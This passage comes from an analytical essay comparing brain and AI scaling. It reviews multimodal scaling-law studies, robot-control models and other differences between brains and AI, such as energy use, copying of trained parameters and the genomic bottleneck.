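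The calculation equates compute with time. A brain twice as large also performs about twice as many operations a year, so four times the compute would take 30 years, not 60. The claim that the larger brain would fall behind is harder to defend. In the standard formula, a larger model has a lower loss than a smaller one after the same amount of data, so the person with the doubled brain should be ahead at every age, though further from their own potential. A weaker version of the argument still holds: without a longer childhood, a bigger brain may gain too little to justify the energy it uses. Gros acknowledges that energy may have limited brain size.

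### Learning from images and sound as well as text

A text-only AI doesn't have to process images or sound. Researchers can measure how much this helps by training one model on text alone and another on text and images, with the same total compute, and comparing how well they predict text. This is the closest available test of the claim that an AI gains from having no body, although it covers only sensing and not the other functions of a body.

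Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, carried out more than 250 training runs with models of 8 million to 30 billion parameters. They used seven kinds of data: text, code, images, captioned images, speech, transcribed speech and molecules written as strings of symbols. They compared models trained on two kinds with pairs of separate models that each learned one kind from the same number of tokens. Their formula for the mixed model's loss is:

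mixed loss = average of the separate losses − S + A'/N^a + B'/D^b

S is the maximum benefit from training on both kinds of data together. The last two terms measure competition between them, which shrinks as the model and the data grow. A small model trained on both kinds does worse than separate models trained on one kind each, but a large enough model does better. For speech and text, the formula predicted the crossover at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. The team then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, and it outperformed the separate models. On this evidence, the advantage of leaving out a sense shrinks with scale and eventually becomes a disadvantage.

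Khandelwal and colleagues found more lasting competition in 268 runs with up to 8.3 billion parameters and 150 billion tokens. In their formula, other kinds of data reduce the effective number of parameters and tokens available for text. If h is the share of tokens that are images and the rest are text:

effective parameters = N·exp(−0.46·h)

effective text tokens = D·exp(−0.56·h)

If a model is trained on 1 trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, the images make up 9% of the tokens and use 9% of the training compute. They also cancel the benefit of about 51 billion text tokens and reduce the effective parameters by 4%. A text-only model would therefore predict text equally well with about 17% less compute, a reduction by a factor of 1.2. If images make up half the tokens, the factor is about 3.3. A factor of 2 comes from spending half the compute on images, and the remaining factor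 of about 1.7 comes from interference between images and text.

These savings depend on the mixture but not on the size of the model, so by this formula leaving out images has only a level effect. The formula predicted eight of nine losses to within 2.6% in three runs not used to fit it, but the largest of those runs used only 200 billion tokens. Other senses may also burden a model less than vision does. Audio had no reliable effect on how much the models learned from each text token, though it still took up some of their capacity.

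*Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan et al., 2026) found almost no competition between vision and language. The researchers trained models on 520 billion text tokens, either alone or with another 520 billion tokens of video, captioned images and recordings of robots navigating. Adding plain video left text prediction as good as before or slightly better. Adding captioned images made it slightly worse, which the researchers attribute to captions being unlike ordinary text. But the models trained on both text and visual data used about twice the total compute, so this comparison doesn't show what happens when total compute is held fixed.

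Tong and colleagues also compared models at 10^21 FLOP, using perplexity, another measure of prediction error for which lower is better. Ordinary models scored 13.3 with images and 13.6 without. Mixture-of-experts models scored 12.3 with images and 12.0 without. If loss falls as compute to the power 0.048, as it did for GPT-3, adding images had about the same effect as a 20% increase in compute for the ordinary models and a 20% decrease for the mixture-of-experts models. If the 10^21 FLOP includes the compute used on image tokens, a model can learn to process images with almost no effect on how well it predicts text. If it covers only the text tokens, the comparison has the same weakness as the larger runs.

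Differences in design could explain much of the disagreement. Khandelwal and colleagues' models predicted images piece by piece, using the same parameters as for text. Tong and colleagues gave images their own processing layers, which by itself reduced text perplexity from 15.9 to 15.1 in one comparison. They also started with an image encoder that other researchers had trained, so their compute budget excludes the compute used to train it.

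Evidence is mixed on whether adding vision changes the slope of loss against compute. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models on mixtures of images and text and found that loss scaled as compute to the power −0.049, almost the same as GPT-3's −0.048. The two figures come from different data, so the match is weak evidence at best that vision leaves the slope unchanged. In Tong and colleagues' ordinary models, the best results required vision data to grow faster than text data. The best ratio of vision to text data would be 14 times higher for a model with 100 billion parameters than for one with a billion. Vision would then take a growing share of compute, and a text-only model would have the steeper slope. But the difference was much smaller in their mixture-of-experts models, and Khandelwal and colleagues found that vision and text have the same best balance between model size and data.

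Training on language can also make a model worse at vision. *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining* (2026) reports that spending half of a fixed budget on text instead of captioned images worsened a model's image-quality score from 48.0 to 65.1, where lower is better. Tong and colleagues found that text improved image generation, but they added the text to a fixed amount of image data, so the model had more compute.

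The order of training also affects performance. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) cites a team that added images to a finished language model and saw its text performance drop immediately, then recover gradually.

Two senses together can also teach things that neither could teach alone. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) trained small networks on pictures and recordings of digits. One task was to add a pictured digit to a spoken one and give the last digit of the sum, which is impossible without both. Only matched pairs of pictures and recordings helped with this task, no matter how many unpaired ones were added. The network learned nothing about the task until it had seen roughly 2,900 different pairs. An animal constantly gets matched experience because it sees, hears and touches the same object. An AI without a body may miss abilities that depend on combining senses, but these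 were simple classification tasks and don't show that general reasoning is one of those abilities.

### Adding a robot's body

Movement is harder to study because there is far less robot data than human-written text. *RoboJEPA* (2026) calls scaling laws in robotics largely an open question for this reason. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024) cites an earlier study that found performance followed a power law in the number of different objects and environments, with exponents between −0.45 and −0.84. If those exponents apply to the error, doubling the number of different objects and environments in training reduces it by 27% to 44%.

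Data also mattered more than model size for a robot model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. The company trained it on 12.5% to 100% of about 20,000 hours of movements that people recorded with hand-held grippers, and separately compared versions with 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports that more data and larger models both made movement predictions more accurate, but the differences between model sizes were smaller.

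The part of Xiaomi's model that generates movements has 18% of the parameters in the smallest version, 12% in the middle one and 14% in the largest. This overhead doesn't appear to take a growing share as the model gets larger. These figures are only a minimum for the share used in sensing and movement, though, because the rest of the model also processes camera images and learns to predict movements.

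Training an existing model to control a robot can badly damage its other abilities. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) describes a model whose score on POPE, a test of whether it can tell which objects are in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after training only on robot data. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary visual questions didn't prevent the damage. POPE asks yes-or-no questions, so a score that low probably means the model had stopped giving usable answers rather than lost all ability to recognise objects. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) cites a more successful method, which keeps the training signal for movement from altering the original model and continues to train that model on images and text.

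Developers can avoid the damage by freezing the original model and training only a new part that controls the robot. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ScaleVLA* with models of 2 billion to 552 billion parameters. On one set of simulated tasks, the largest succeeded 87.8% of the time after 10 demonstrations per task, while a 2-billion-parameter model reached 85.6% after 50. On a real robot with two arms, the largest plugged in a charger in 9 of 10 attempts and the small one in 4.

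General ability therefore seems to make a body easier to control. In simulated kitchens, models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters all succeeded 22–26% of the time after 30 demonstrations per task, and only the 552-billion-parameter model did better, at 30.7%. Its size may not be the only reason, because it also had a newer, different design. The experiment also can't show whether having a body improves a model's thinking, because the models were frozen and learned nothing from the robot.

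No experiment here compares the language performance of two models trained from scratch with equal compute, one on text alone and the other on text and robot control. The closest is Tong and colleagues' experiment with the full mixture, which included the navigation recordings. The model trained on that mixture predicted text only slightly worse than the text-only model, but it had extra compute, and navigation is much simpler than controlling a pair of hands.

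### Other differences between brains and AI

Evolution selects for surviving offspring, not for ability per unit of computation, so brains could be far from the scaling law's best balance, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. Returns among animals therefore probably underestimate what AI developers can achieve. But developers select for high test scores, and a system can improve at tests faster than at the work they represent, so slopes measured on tests may be too steep.

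Energy limits brains more than AI, even though an H100 chip draws up to 700 watts to do roughly the computation that a brain does on 20 watts. Developers can buy more power, which lets AI reach a given amount of compute sooner but doesn't change what that compute achieves.

Estimates of running compute that reflect limits on response time tend to be too low for AI systems that can take as long as they like. Even robots can use much larger models without a proportional increase in response time. Yu and colleagues' largest model had 276 times as many parameters as the smallest but took only 1.9 times as long to choose its next movements (216 milliseconds against 115). It used four chips instead of one and activated only a fraction of its parameters at a time. A brain with 276 times as many neurons would have much longer connections and slower signals.

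Developers can also copy a trained model's parameters and build new systems on them without repeating the training, as Yu and colleagues did. A forecaster who assumes that each new AI system must learn everything from scratch will therefore overestimate the compute it needs. Copying does not change the slope of ability against training compute.

AI also learns from the accumulated writing of earlier generations, which lowers the compute it needs to match people. This writing may stop helping once AI reaches the limits of human knowledge, in which case returns measured below that level would overstate returns above it. Reinforcement learning could compensate for the lost benefit where a computer can check the answers.

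Khan and Venkatesan explain in *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* that the human genome, with 3.2 billion base pairs, is far too small to specify the brain's 100 trillion connections, so it can only provide rules for growing a brain that learns. Those rules still give a newborn useful tendencies that evolution has refined over hundreds of millions of years. A new AI model usually starts from random parameters, so it may need more compute than a person's lifetime of learning suggests.

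An AI's abilities are more uneven than any animal's, which is why Davidson widened his estimate of the effective FLOP gap. In Yu and colleagues' hardest simulated assembly task, no robot system succeeded more than 1.3% of the time, including the one built on the 552-billion-parameter model. Any single scale, whether IQ or the Epoch Capabilities Index, averages over such differences.
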